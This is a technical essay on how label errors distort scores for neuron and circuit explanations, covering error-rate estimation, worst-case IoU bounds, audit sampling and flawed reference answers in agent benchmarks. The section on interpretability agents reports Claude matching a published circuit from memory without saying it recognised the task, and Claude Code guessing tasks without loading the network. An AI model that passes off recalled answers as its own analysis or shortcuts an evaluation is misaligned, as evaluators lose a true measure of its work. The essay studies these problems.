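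### Estimating error rates without trusted labels

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate raters' error rates from their ratings alone. The method first treats the majority vote as correct and estimates each rater's α and β from it. It then uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each image has the concept, giving more weight to more accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) describes models of this type that also estimate each item's difficulty, and notes that they can identify spammers.

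Three raters are just enough to solve for the seven unknowns, which are the prevalence and each rater's α and β. Their yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, which give seven independent frequencies. The solution also requires that the raters err independently and do better than chance.

The method relies entirely on raters agreeing more often than chance would predict. For two raters with 13% error rates, the covariance between their labels is 0.74² × π(1 − π), or about 0.00055 for the lizards. Even if three people label all 50,000 images, chance alone gives each pair's covariance a standard error of 0.00051, nearly as large as the covariance itself.

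Shared mistakes are worse, because they look like real agreement. Suppose the dataset also has 50 photos of salamanders, and each rater calls 87% of them lizards. The ratings for the salamanders look exactly like those for the lizards, so the method would conclude that there are 100 lizards. Language models with similar training data may well share mistakes like this, so using three as raters could produce a confident consensus on the wrong label.

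Crowdsourcing can also leave no data for estimating an individual rater's β. In the study of the five explanation methods, a task consisted of 15 images, so someone who did only one task might never see the concept. The team avoided this problem by assuming one error rate for everybody, which is crude.

### Checking the positives

For rare concepts, trusted labels are more efficient when used on the images that the rater marked "present". If a careful person checks only the about 6,537 images that the 13% rater marked as lizards, the false positives disappear and the perfect neuron's correlation rises from 0.07 to 0.93. This takes 13% of the work of relabeling every image.

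The checker has to reject almost all the false labels, though. If it keeps every real lizard but also accepts 1% of the false ones, 65 false lizards remain alongside 43 or 44 real ones, and the correlation is only 0.59. The check also doesn't find lizards mislabeled "absent", so a small weighted sample of the "absent" labels is still necessary, preferably one that oversamples images on which the neuron fires.

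## How much a wrong explanation can hide behind label errors

Rechecking removes many label errors but rarely all of them, so it helps to know how much the remaining errors could change a score. The guarantees published so far for neuron explanations bound the error from an unlucky choice of probing dataset, but they assume that its labels are correct.

### Guarantees against an unlucky sample

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat explaining a neuron as machine learning in reverse, a search for a concept that matches part of a network rather than for a network that matches human labels. This lets them use theorems from machine learning about how well a score on a random sample reflects the score on the whole population.

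Suppose there are |*C*| candidate concepts. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's score on the probing dataset lies within *r* of its population score. The winner's population score is then at most 2*r* below that of the best candidate, because the sample may flatter the winner by *r* and shortchange the best one by *r*. For accuracy on *n* inputs,

*r* = √(ln(2|*C*|/δ) / 2*n*)

For the ROC area, *n*ρ(1 − ρ) replaces *n*, where ρ is the share of inputs labeled with the concept. For IoU, the number of inputs that are active or labeled replaces *n*. With 1,000 concepts, 50,000 images and δ = 5%, the formulas give these values:

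| Score | Case | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | any concept | 0.01 |
| ROC area | 10% of images labeled | 0.03 |
| ROC area | 0.1% of images labeled | 0.33 |
| IoU | 2,500 images active or labeled | 0.05 |
| IoU | 140 images active or labeled | 0.19 |

Simulations by Yan and colleagues show the same pattern. Accuracy stabilized fastest, and the area under the ROC curve performed well for a concept present in 5% of inputs but poorly for one present in 0.1%.

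Accuracy settles fast, but it can barely separate a right explanation from a similar wrong one. For the neuron that detects 50 lizards among 50,000 images, "lizard" has an accuracy of 1 and "reptile" 0.999. By the theorem, about 24 million images are needed to guarantee the right choice between them with 99% probability. IoU settles more slowly, but "lizard" leads by 0.5 on that score, so about 98,000 images are enough.

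### Bootstrap sets of candidate concepts

Yan and colleagues also measure how much the chosen concept depends on which images are in the dataset. They create 100 new datasets by sampling images from the original with replacement (bootstrapping), explain the unit on each, and count how often each concept is chosen. They then add concepts to a candidate set, most frequent first, until the set accounts for a specified share of the runs. For CLIP-Dissect on one network, this took only about 30% more time than a single explanation, because the runs share most of the computation.

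They compared CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection, which matches activations to regions that annotators marked in images. The table gives the average share of runs won by the top concept, followed by the average number of concepts needed to cover 90% of runs.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 79%; 2.1 | 91%; 1.3 | 28%; 7.0 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 67%; 3.1 | 51%; 5.9 | 54%; 5.6 |

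The 90% is a share of bootstrap runs. The experiment didn't measure the share of neurons whose true concept is in the set.

A theorem is supposed to supply that missing guarantee. It assumes that the right concept is on the list and leads every other by a fixed margin, and that a single run picks a wrong concept with probability at most *p*. If the set covers 95 of 100 runs, the guaranteed probability that it contains the right concept is the probability that at most four runs are wrong, which is 99.7% for *p* = 1%.

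However, the calculation treats the runs as independent, even though they all reuse the same images. With 1,000 runs and a set covering 950 of them, the formula gives a probability of almost 100%, although the runs add no new images. If the original dataset is misleading, most of the resampled ones will be too. (The last line of the proof also swaps *p* and 1 − *p*, so it doesn't match the theorem.) The sets are useful for showing that an explanation is unstable, but I wouldn't rely on the stated probability.

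### A guaranteed match to the labels

Yan and colleagues define a concept as a function that returns the label given by an annotator or by SigLIP. The "population score" is therefore the score based on the labels that the same labelers would give to unlimited inputs, including their mistakes.

Label errors affect accuracy far more than sampling error does. The sampling term above is 0.01. If labels are wrong at random 13% of the time, a perfect explanation has an expected accuracy of 0.87, which is 0.13 too low. Using 100 times as many images reduces the sampling term to 0.001, but the label error remains 0.13.

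We can extend the guarantee to cover wrong labels. Each one changes accuracy by at most 1/*n*, regardless of how the errors are distributed. So if at most a share η of each concept's labels is wrong, the true accuracy is within *r* + η of the measured one, and the winner may be up to 2(*r* + η) worse than the best candidate. Here that bound is 0.28 instead of 0.02.

Bootstrapping can't reveal label errors either, because a mislabeled image keeps its label in every resampled dataset. For example, ImageNet's mislabeled canoes could cause a kayak unit to be explained as "canoe" in all 100 runs, making the wrong explanation look stable.

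### The worst case for IoU

Suppose a unit is active on 100 of 50,000 images, 100 images have the label "kettle", and 60 images are in both groups. The intersection *I* is 60, the union *U* is 140, and IoU is 0.43. Correcting a wrong label has one of four effects:

| Unit | Recorded label | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| active | present | *I* falls by 1 |
| active | absent | *I* rises by 1 |
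| inactive | present | *U* falls by 1 |
| inactive | absent | *U* rises by 1 |

Since *I* is never larger than *U*, changing *I* by one moves the ratio at least as much as changing *U* by one. The most damaging errors are therefore all on active images and all in the same direction. If at most *k* labels are wrong,

(*I* − *k*)/*U* ≤ true IoU ≤ (*I* + *k*)/*U*

with 0 and 1 as the outer limits. For *k* = 20, the true IoU could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.57, although 20 labels are only 0.04% of the dataset. With 80 wrong labels, or 0.16%, the range is 0 to 1 and the score tells us nothing.

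The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset. It depends on the number of wrong labels relative to the 140 images in the union, so an audit that finds 99.96% of labels correct doesn't rule out a large effect. Collecting ten times as many images of the same kind, labeled in the same way, would reduce the sampling term for IoU from 0.19 to 0.06, but the label term, *k*/*U*, would stay at 0.14.

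### When the better explanation is certain to stay ahead

Suppose the runner-up for the same unit is "pot", with an intersection of 45 and a union of 150, for an IoU of 0.30. If each concept has at most *k* wrong labels, "kettle" is certain to stay ahead when its lowest possible score is above the highest possible score for "pot":

(*I*₁ − *k*)/*U*₁ > (*I*₂ + *k*)/*U*₂

Solving for *k* gives

*k* < (*I*₁*U*₂ − *I*₂*U*₁) / (*U*₁ + *U*₂)

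which is 2,700/290, or 9.3. "Kettle" therefore survives any nine errors in each set of labels, but ten can reverse the order, to 0.36 against 0.37. This takes only ten confused images, because an annotator who calls a pot a kettle makes both labels wrong at once.

If we only know the total number of label errors across both concepts, the leading concept is sure to stay ahead as long as that total is below the gap in IoU times the smaller union. Here that limit is 0.129 × 140, or about 18 errors.

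### Random errors and worst-case errors

Twenty errors do much less harm if they are unrelated to the unit. If they are false "kettle" labels scattered at random, nearly all of them fall on inactive images, and removing them raises IoU from 0.43 to 60/120, or 0.50. If the annotators instead missed 20 kettles at random, about 12 of those are on active images, and the true IoU is 72/148, or 0.49. In both cases the explanation is better than the measured IoU suggests. The true IoU is as low as 0.29, the lower end of the range, only if the unit is active on the same 20 objects that the annotators mistook for kettles.

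Targeted errors also need far fewer flipped labels than random errors to reverse a ranking. Diochnos constructs a case in which changing slightly more than ε/2 of the labels forces a learner to choose a rule with an error rate of at least ε. The same arithmetic applies when two neurons are compared on how accurately they detect a concept. Suppose they differ on 100 images and the better neuron is right on all of them. Flipping 51 of those labels puts the worse neuron ahead. Random errors at a rate of 13% flip about 6,500 labels across the dataset but only about 13 of those 100, so the better neuron almost certainly stays ahead.

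*SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of the reference answers are wrong in the development set of BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. It concludes that systems whose accuracy differs by less than 5.09 percentage points are statistically indistinguishable, so the top system can't be separated from the next 20. In the worst case, where the errors could fall anywhere, they could reverse a lead of up to 74 points, because each wrong reference answer can both fail the better system and credit the worse one.

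Real errors lie between these extremes, and they have patterns. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels of POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is present in an image. On the subset with randomly chosen absent objects, the correction nearly doubled most models' false positives. On the "adversarial" subset, where the absent objects would fit the scene, false positives fell, most likely because more of the objects labeled absent were actually present. Some models with the best F1 scores dropped to the bottom of the ranking. Annotators of probing datasets could easily make the same kind of mistake, and a unit that responds to a scene would tend to fire on the mislabeled images.

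### Partial identification

Statisticians have a general theory for ranges like these. Manski and Molinari (2008), in *Skip sequencing*, define the identification region of a quantity as the set of values that remain possible given unlimited data and our assumptions. The quantity is identified if this region is a single point, and partially identified if the region is larger than a point but excludes some logically possible values.

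Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, worked out the region for data with errors. Let *Q* be the observed share of some outcome and λ an upper limit on the share of wrong records. If the errors can follow any pattern, the true share lies between

*Q* − λ and *Q* + λ

If the errors strike independently of the truth, it lies between

(*Q* − λ)/(1 − λ) and *Q*/(1 − λ)

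Both ranges are cut off at 0 and 1, and neither can be narrowed without further information. In the kettle example, 60% of the active images have the label. If up to 20% of these images' labels are wrong, the true share is between 40% and 80% for arbitrary errors, and between 50% and 75% for independent ones. If we know α and β exactly, we can calculate the true share exactly with the Rogan–Gladen correction. The narrower ranges rely on stronger assumptions and are valid only if those assumptions hold.

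*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of the field, stresses that Horowitz and Manski's approach differs from the usual study of robustness. They work out which truths could have produced the data they have, whereas robust statistics assumes a known truth and measures how far errors could move an estimate. Someone with a finished set of labels and a score needs Horowitz and Manski's approach.

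For rare concepts, label errors could often account for all the overlap between a unit and a label. Horowitz and Manski quote a view from robust statistics that routine data normally contain 1–10% gross errors. Even a 1% error rate means 500 wrong labels in 50,000, so the worst-case IoU is zero unless the unit and the label coincide on more than 500 images.

Several raters per image can narrow the range without assuming that their errors are independent of the unit. *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (2023) bounds a classifier's performance from imperfect labels alone. It takes the probability of each true label given each pattern of votes, then considers every way in which truth and prediction could overlap. For example, suppose that images on which two of three raters voted "lizard" have a 26% probability of showing one. If a unit fires on 10% of these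 images, anywhere from none to all of the active ones could show lizards. If the probability were 99%, at least 90% of the active images would have to show one. The bounds are tight only when the votes make the true label nearly certain, and they fail if the probabilities are wrong, for instance because the raters make the same mistakes.

### Error margins for neuron labels

Dalal and colleagues took a more empirical approach in their paper on error margins. A label's error margin is the percentage of images without the concept that still activate the neuron. They measured it on Google Images, using photos from other search terms as the images without the concept, at four activation thresholds: above zero, and above 20%, 40% and 60% of the neuron's maximum. They considered each neuron's three best labels and kept those for which at least 80% of matching photos activated the neuron.

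They then checked whether the margins held on 1,050 randomly chosen ADE20K images. Groups of five Mechanical Turk workers went through 30 images at a time and ticked every concept that applied from a list of 33. Each worker earned $5 for about 40 minutes. The paper gives no rule for combining the five answers. Counting a concept as present after a single tick would add false labels, while requiring a majority would add misses.

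The table shows the result for "buffet" and for all 33 labels. A margin held if the ADE20K percentage was no higher than the Google percentage.

| Activation threshold | "Buffet" margin, Google | "Buffet", ADE20K | Margins that failed | Labels "confirmed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0 | 32.7% | 40.1% | 5 of 33 | 13 |
| above 20% | 12.4% | 25.8% | 5 of 33 | 15 |
| above 40% | 3.7% | 9.5% | 15 of 33 | 21 |
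| above 60% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 18 of 33 | 23 |

Most margins held at the two lower thresholds, but more than half failed at the highest. Dalal and colleagues still count more labels as confirmed at higher thresholds, because they call a label confirmed if a Mann–Whitney test finds a significant difference between the two datasets. Of the 72 confirmed results, 21 have an ADE20K percentage above the margin. For "cross_walk" at the 40% threshold, the margin is 1.5% and the ADE20K figure is 9.8%, yet the label counts as confirmed with p = 0.0006. This is probably because the test compares the overall ranking of activations, not the share above a threshold.

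A second test compared the datasets using only the confirmed labels, a choice that favors a positive result. Even so, its p-value at the 60% threshold is 0.058 in the full table, though it is listed as "<0.05" in the main table.

In a later version of the paper, Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that neuron 62 behaves differently on the two datasets and argue that such differences "strengthen our findings". I don't think that follows. The margin depends on what the other images show, and ADE20K may well have more of the dining rooms that this neuron seems to respond to. A margin measured on one collection therefore may not hold on another.

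Missing labels can also inflate the margins, especially the small ones. Suppose 5% of the images counted as buffet-free do contain a buffet, and the neuron exceeds 60% of its maximum on 16% of real buffets. Those mislabeled images would produce a margin of 0.8%, equal to the Google figure, even if the neuron never responded that strongly to anything else.

Even a margin that holds has to be combined with the prevalence to give the share of activations that are wrong. If *T* is the share of concept images that activate the neuron, *F* the margin and π the prevalence, that share is

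(1 − π)*F* / [(1 − π)*F* + π*T*]

For "buffet" with a threshold of zero, *T* is 83.6% and *F* is 32.7%. If 1% of images show a buffet, about 97% of the activations are false alarms. Raising the threshold to 60% of the maximum reduces *F* to 0.8%, but at least 45% of the activations are still false alarms, even if every real buffet passes the higher threshold.

Requiring several neurons to fire together helps only a little when the concept is rare. Neuron 22 alone fires on 99% of skyscraper photos and 55% of other photos. Neurons 22, 26, 54 and 63 fire together on 81% of skyscraper photos and 13% of other photos. If 1% of photos show skyscrapers, requiring all four neurons to fire lowers the share of detections that are false only from 98% to 94%.

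### Which labels to recheck, and how many

The worst-case bound suggests which labels to recheck first, because it shows which errors can change the score most. In the earlier example, "kettle" has an IoU of 0.43 and "pot" has an IoU of 0.30.

1. Check both labels on all 100 active images, which takes 200 judgments. A wrong label here moves IoU the most. The checker shouldn't see the recorded labels or know that the unit fired.
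2. Check the 40 inactive images labeled "kettle" and the 50 labeled "pot", for another 90 judgments. If all 50 "pot" labels were false, the IoU of "pot" would rise to 45/100 and overtake "kettle".
3. Check a random sample of the 49,860 images that are inactive and not labeled "kettle". Any kettles there would enlarge the union and lower the leader's score. Missed pots on inactive images can only hurt the runner-up, so there is no need to look for them.

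The first step includes images on which the unit and the label agree, since both can make the same mistake. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines benchmarks made of images that models get wrong. On part of ImageNet-Hard, about half of the best model's errors were on images with no correct accepted answer. But once the wrong labels were removed, 13% of the model's successes no longer counted either, because it had named things that weren't in the picture.

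The smaller the lead of "kettle" over "pot", the larger the third sample must be. If the first two steps confirm every label, "kettle" stays ahead as long as the annotators missed fewer than 60 kettles, because 60 missed kettles would lower its IoU to 60/(140 + 60) = 0.30, the same as that of "pot". If a random sample of *n* images contains no kettle, we can be 95% confident that at most about 3/*n* of the remaining images contain one. Setting 3/*n* × 49,860 equal to 60 gives a sample of about 2,500 images. The whole audit then takes about 2,800 judgments, compared with 100,000 labels for the two concepts. If "pot" had an IoU of 0.40, only ten missed kettles would produce a tie, and the sample would have to be about 15,000 images.

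Lawyers have the same problem when they search large collections and need to know how many relevant documents they missed. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that a small sample of the unretrieved documents may contain no relevant ones, which misleadingly suggests perfect recall. Fixing the sample size doesn't solve this. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes the field's "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate the share of missed documents to within two percentage points. Two percent of 49,860 images is about 1,000, and that many missed kettles would reduce the IoU to 0.05.

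If the sample contains one missed kettle, the 95% limit is about 4.7/*n*, so the audit needs about 3,900 images instead of 2,500. But extending the sample until the result looks good raises the risk of confirming a wrong winner. Election auditors avoid this with sequential tests, which allow for repeated looks at the data. *RiLACS* (2021) describes audits that check random ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or every ballot has been counted. If the reported winner is wrong, the chance of confirming it anyway stays below a limit set in advance.

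Sampling all images evenly, as in a simple ballot audit, would be inefficient here. For a 1% risk, *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) gives an initial sample size of about 10 divided by the margin as a fraction of all ballots. A lead of 18 labels in 50,000 would then require about 28,000 images, whereas checking the union first takes about 4,100 judgments at the same risk. The comparison is rough because a wrong ballot and a wrong label don't shift the result in quite the same way.

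These numbers assume that the checkers are right. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that relabeling can leave errors in place and add new ones. The automated judges in *Hard or Mislabeled?* missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found. If the checkers missed a third of the kettles, the third sample would have to be 1.5 times as large, or about 3,700 images. False alarms would be worse, because a checker who wrongly sees a kettle in 1% of images would report about 25 in a sample of 2,500 that contains none, and the audit would fail. A second person should therefore check every kettle reported in the third step, which adds little work because there should be few.

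## When the reference explanation itself is wrong

Rechecking labels only helps evaluators who test an explanation on inputs. Other evaluators compare it with a reference explanation that someone has already written. If the reference is wrong, a correct explanation scores lower than one that repeats the mistake.

A common way to test AI agents that do research is to have them study something that researchers have already published on, and grade them on whether they reach the same conclusions.

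### Grading an agent against published circuits

A circuit is a set of network components that together carry out one task. In a language model, these are mostly attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones, and MLPs, blocks of neurons that process each position separately. The best-known circuit lets the small model GPT-2 finish a sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". According to the published explanation, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and heads called "name movers" copy "Mary" to the end.

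In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that explains the components of a known circuit and graded it against six published analyses. The last column of the table gives the share of components in the largest published group.

| Task | Network | Components | Published groups | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient | GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 | 22% |
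| Name the recipient | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 | 29% |
| Name a later year | GPT-2 small | 12 | 2 | 67% |
| Finish an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 | 3 | 50% |
| Give an object's color | GPT-2 Medium | 27 | 3 | 41% |
| Say what a box contains | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 | 63% |

The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 example prompts and one component at a time. It could look at where a head directs its attention and which words a component's output favors. It could also use activation patching, which replaces a component's output with the output from a different prompt, to see how the model's prediction changed. After each round it wrote several hypotheses and designed new experiments, often with its own prompts. It averaged 4.5 rounds and about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then sorted the components into groups with the same function.

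For comparison, a one-shot baseline gave Claude the results of a fixed set of experiments and asked for an explanation straight away.

GPT-5 judged each explanation by matching it to one of the published descriptions for that task. The explanation counted as correct if GPT-5 chose the description published for the component being explained. The team also compared the agent's groups with the published ones without using a judge.

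Both systems scored fairly well, but neither consistently matched the published analyses. The agent did no better overall than the one-shot baseline, despite its extra experiments. The scores should also be compared with what simple guessing would achieve, because the judge has so few descriptions to choose from. An explainer that gave every head in the box task the most common role would be right 63% of the time. In the year task, the two published groups are the attention heads and the MLPs, so a component's type is enough to identify its group.

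### Faults in the published answers

Some of the disagreements between the agent and the reference explanation came from problems in the reference. In the published analysis of Pythia-160M, one head is labeled a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't show this consistently, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may still be fair for sentences about Mary and John, the subject of the original analysis, but it is misleading as a general description of the head.

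The box task had a larger problem. Its prompts list which object is in which box and then ask about one of them. The published analysis describes 40 heads as "value fetchers", which find the right object and copy it to the end of the prompt. The team ran three tests on each of these heads, using 500 examples:

- Only 12 of the 40 heads gave the correct object the most attention in more than half of the examples. One head did so in 2%.
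- For five heads, the output pointed most strongly to a wrong object from the list in more than half of the examples.
- Replacing a head's output with one from another prompt made the correct answer more likely, by at least 1%, in only 3% to 18% of examples. So none of the heads regularly got in the way of the right answer.

The group as a whole may well fetch values, even though the description doesn't fit many of its members. But each head is graded separately. If the description is wrong for the 28 heads that fell short on attention, and the answer key is right about the other 36 components, a perfect explainer could score as low as 56%, below the 63% for calling every component a value fetcher.

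### Answers from memory

An agent can also match the reference explanation because it has already read it. The team asked Claude what it knew about the GPT-2 circuit for the Mary and John task, without letting it run any experiments. Claude named 16 of the 18 heads by layer and number and put them in their published groups. It left out the two heads that make the correct name less likely, and it added two wrong entries to another group. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered parts of the circuit.

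This would have been easy to miss, because Claude didn't mention during the experiments that it recognized the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the paper's terminology. On the box task, it said it didn't know the circuit but guessed a mechanism much like the published one.

To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues blended its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mix, and then it fell sharply. Shuffling wouldn't have mattered if Claude had only been reciting the paper, so Claude clearly used the results. But it had been instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it may have followed shuffled results even where it remembered better ones. Memory could still have helped when the results were clean. The experiment also doesn't measure the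 effect of a wrong reference explanation, because the noise was added only to Claude's evidence.

### Swapping components instead of consulting a key

The team proposes a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model. For each pair of heads, the check swaps the weights that determine where a head attends and, separately, the weights that determine what it copies. The distance between the heads is the average of the shifts that the two swaps cause in the model's next-word probabilities.

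Heads in the same group should be close together and far from other groups. The silhouette score measures this. If a head's average distance is *a* to its own group and *b* to the nearest other group, its score is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

This ranges from −1 to 1, and a grouping's score is the average over its heads. The table leaves out the year task, whose heads all belong to one published group.

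| Task | Random groups | Published | Agent (mean) | One-shot (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Recipient, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronym | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Color | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

All the published groupings easily beat random ones. In four of the five tasks, runs with a higher silhouette score tended to agree better with the published groups, so someone without published groups could use the score to choose among runs. The exception was Pythia, where the score and the agreement were almost unrelated.

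Even the published groupings never score above 0.21. Either heads don't fall into neat groups or swapping weights is a crude way to compare them. The check also covers only attention heads and doesn't test their descriptions, so a group of interchangeable heads can score well even if its description is wrong. For example, the published grouping for the box task has the second-highest score in the table, although most of its value fetchers failed the attention test.

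### Benchmarks with built-in answers

Researchers can get a more trustworthy reference explanation by building a system themselves and testing whether an explainer can work out what it does. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 2,000 small functions written for this purpose, ranging from arithmetic to operations like reversing a word. The explainer can try any input but can't see the code.

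Some of the functions have deliberate faults. Of the basic numeric functions, 15% add random noise to their output, and 15% return random values on part of their range. Another function returns a country's capital unless the country is in Asia. The key describes these faults, so they test whether an explainer detects exceptions, not whether it can handle a wrong key. An agent based on GPT-4, the best at the time, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately and often missed such exceptions. Current models would presumably do much better.

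Even a reference explanation built into a function can be slightly wrong. In some FIND functions, the language model Vicuna-13B rates how closely a word relates to a concept. For "road transport", it gave "car" and "bus" 0.98, "motorcycle" 0.95 and "bicycle" only 0.41. "Motor vehicles on roads" arguably describes that function better than the reference explanation does.

Scores also depend on the grading method. GPT-4's descriptions of string functions scored 82% when a grader had to pick the matching example out of three. When Schwettmann and colleagues ran code that GPT-4 wrote for the same kind of function, the code produced the right outputs 23% of the time.

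FIND's functions aren't parts of a trained network, so a good score on them may not carry over to real units. The tool Tracr comes closer to a real network by compiling short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The program specifies what each component does, but the weights look unnatural. InterpBench trains new networks to match the compiled ones component by component, which gives more realistic weights.

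In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) turned 84 of the InterpBench networks into a test for agents. They traced each of 163 components back to a variable in the original program, then labeled each component with a short description and one of five role tags. They left out the Mary-and-John task because agents might remember it. Their own agent observes a component, forms a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the network.

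The last column of the table comes from a separate trial on Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. The trial used ten components of a circuit that adds three numbers.

| Model running the agent | Correct role tags | Description quality (0 to 1) | Tasks identified | Llama components correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1 of 10 |
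| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | not tested |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because tagging every component with the most common role would be right 44% of the time.

The Llama trial shows that the benchmark gives up some realism by using built networks. Gemini identified the most tasks on those networks but did by far the worst on Llama, a real network, where it often mistook signals that merely correlate with the answer for causes. The trial's ten components are too few for a firm ranking, and the researchers had to work out Llama's answer key from their own experiments, so the key itself might be wrong. But the built networks are also very small, with about two annotated components each on average.

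Even when the reference explanation is correct, matching it doesn't show that the agent analyzed the network. On 31 of the tasks, Khan and colleagues compared their agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent free to choose its own approach. Each identified 77% of the tasks. Claude Code ran a causal test in only 15 cases, and in four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network.

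None of these three papers corrupts the answer key on purpose to see what happens to the grades, but the role tags would make this easy to try. Suppose a random 20% of the tags are wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other four roles. An agent with a true accuracy of *A* then has an expected score of

0.8*A* + 0.05(1 − *A*)

Claude would fall from 79% to 64% and Qwen from 67% to 55%. Claude would still lead, but by 9 points instead of 12. Errors that match an agent's own mistakes are far more harmful. Ten wrong tags out of 163 would put Qwen ahead if each one marked a correct answer from Claude as wrong and a mistake by Qwen as right.

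### Explainers trained on machine-written descriptions

Machine-written descriptions also serve as training data for new explainers, as they did for *SAEExplainer*. The new explainer may then learn the errors in those descriptions.

In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) had language models describe their own SAE features. The model receives a question about the meaning of a placeholder word, with the feature's vector in place of that word. Training changes only a small adapter, not the model. In its simplest form, the adapter multiplies the vector by one number and adds a fixed vector, called the bias. It learns from descriptions generated by an earlier automated pipeline.

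To score a description, the model writes short conversations that fit it, and the team counts how many activate the feature.

| Descriptions | Llama 70B | Llama 8B | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 50% | 51% | 33% |
| Original labels and paraphrases | 60% | 56% | 39% |
| Best adapter | 70% | 59% | 39% |

The paper's main comparison is 70% for the adapter against 50% for the original labels. But the adapter's result was selected from six different descriptions per feature, while the original label's only alternatives were five copies of itself. Compared with the paraphrases, which are a fairer baseline, the adapter gains about 9 points on the largest model, 3 on the 8B model and nothing on Gemma. This score also can't penalize a description for being too narrow. On a second test, in which a judge must recognize texts that activate the feature, the adapter beat the paraphrases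 on the 70B model and roughly tied with the original labels on the 8B model.

An explainer can improve on its training labels because unrelated errors tend to cancel out. One feature shared the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet" with 50 others, and only 2% of the conversations generated from that label activated the feature. The adapter labeled it "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", and 100% of the conversations generated from the new label activated it. (Pepper and colleagues say they picked this example for effect.) The adapter was trained on thousands of other labels and had too few parameters to memorize each one. A version with 16.8 million parameters largely memorized its training labels and predicted the labels of new features less well than one with about 528,000.

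Errors that most of the labels share don't cancel out. To show how a shared trait spreads, the team converted all the training labels to capital letters. Every description came out in capitals when the feature's vector had little weight in the model, but only about 1% did when it had a lot. The best-scoring descriptions were almost as accurate as the normal adapter's, but 58% of them were in capitals, compared with 0.1% for the normal adapter. The team didn't test false content, but the adapter would probably learn an error such as calling every kayak a canoe in the same way.

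Many SAE labels describe a single word or token, and there is some evidence that an adapter trained on them learns to do the same. Researchers tested adapters on questions with an unstated middle step, such as where the author of *The Republic* was born, and checked whether any description mentioned the missing name, in this case Plato. An adapter trained on encyclopedia topics found the missing name in 91% of 500 questions, while one trained on SAE labels found it in 66% and often just named the current word. The two adapters were also trained on different kinds of vector, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

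Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, retrained the model itself instead of an adapter, using Neuronpedia's labels as the ground truth. A simulator predicted activations slightly better from their best explainer's descriptions than from the labels, with average correlations of 0.456 and 0.433. They attribute this to noise in the labels. However, the simulator was also trained on Neuronpedia labels, so it may predict better from descriptions in the same style and share some of the labels' errors.

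Li and colleagues also had a language model rate how similar each description was to Neuronpedia's label. The label gets 100 by definition, so a description that corrects a bad label loses points. One explainer, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 77, which no other explainer beat, but its correlation of 0.427 was no better than the labels' own. A high similarity rating therefore doesn't show that an explainer has improved on its training data.

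### Checks of public label databases

The first row of the table above is a check of existing labels. On another set of features from the 8B model, with labels from Neuronpedia, only 37% of the conversations that the model wrote from a label activated the feature. For about a third of the features, none did. A correct label can also fail this test, so these figures aren't error rates. The model writing the conversations was small, its instructions asked for very short ones, and some features may need more context before they activate.

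A forum post, *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, reports even worse results for 40 features of Gemma 3 27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote new labels from each feature's five strongest examples, but the labels scored close to chance when tested on the examples ranked sixth to fifteenth. One feature's top three examples were about selling on the website Redbubble, but the seventh was a software release note and the eighth an article about an Indian bandit.

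The author admits that this split was inadequate, since labels written from the strongest examples were tested only on weaker ones. The labels were also new, so the experiment doesn't measure the quality of Neuronpedia's stored labels. But several of Neuronpedia's methods also generate labels from the top examples, which can make a feature look more specific than it is.
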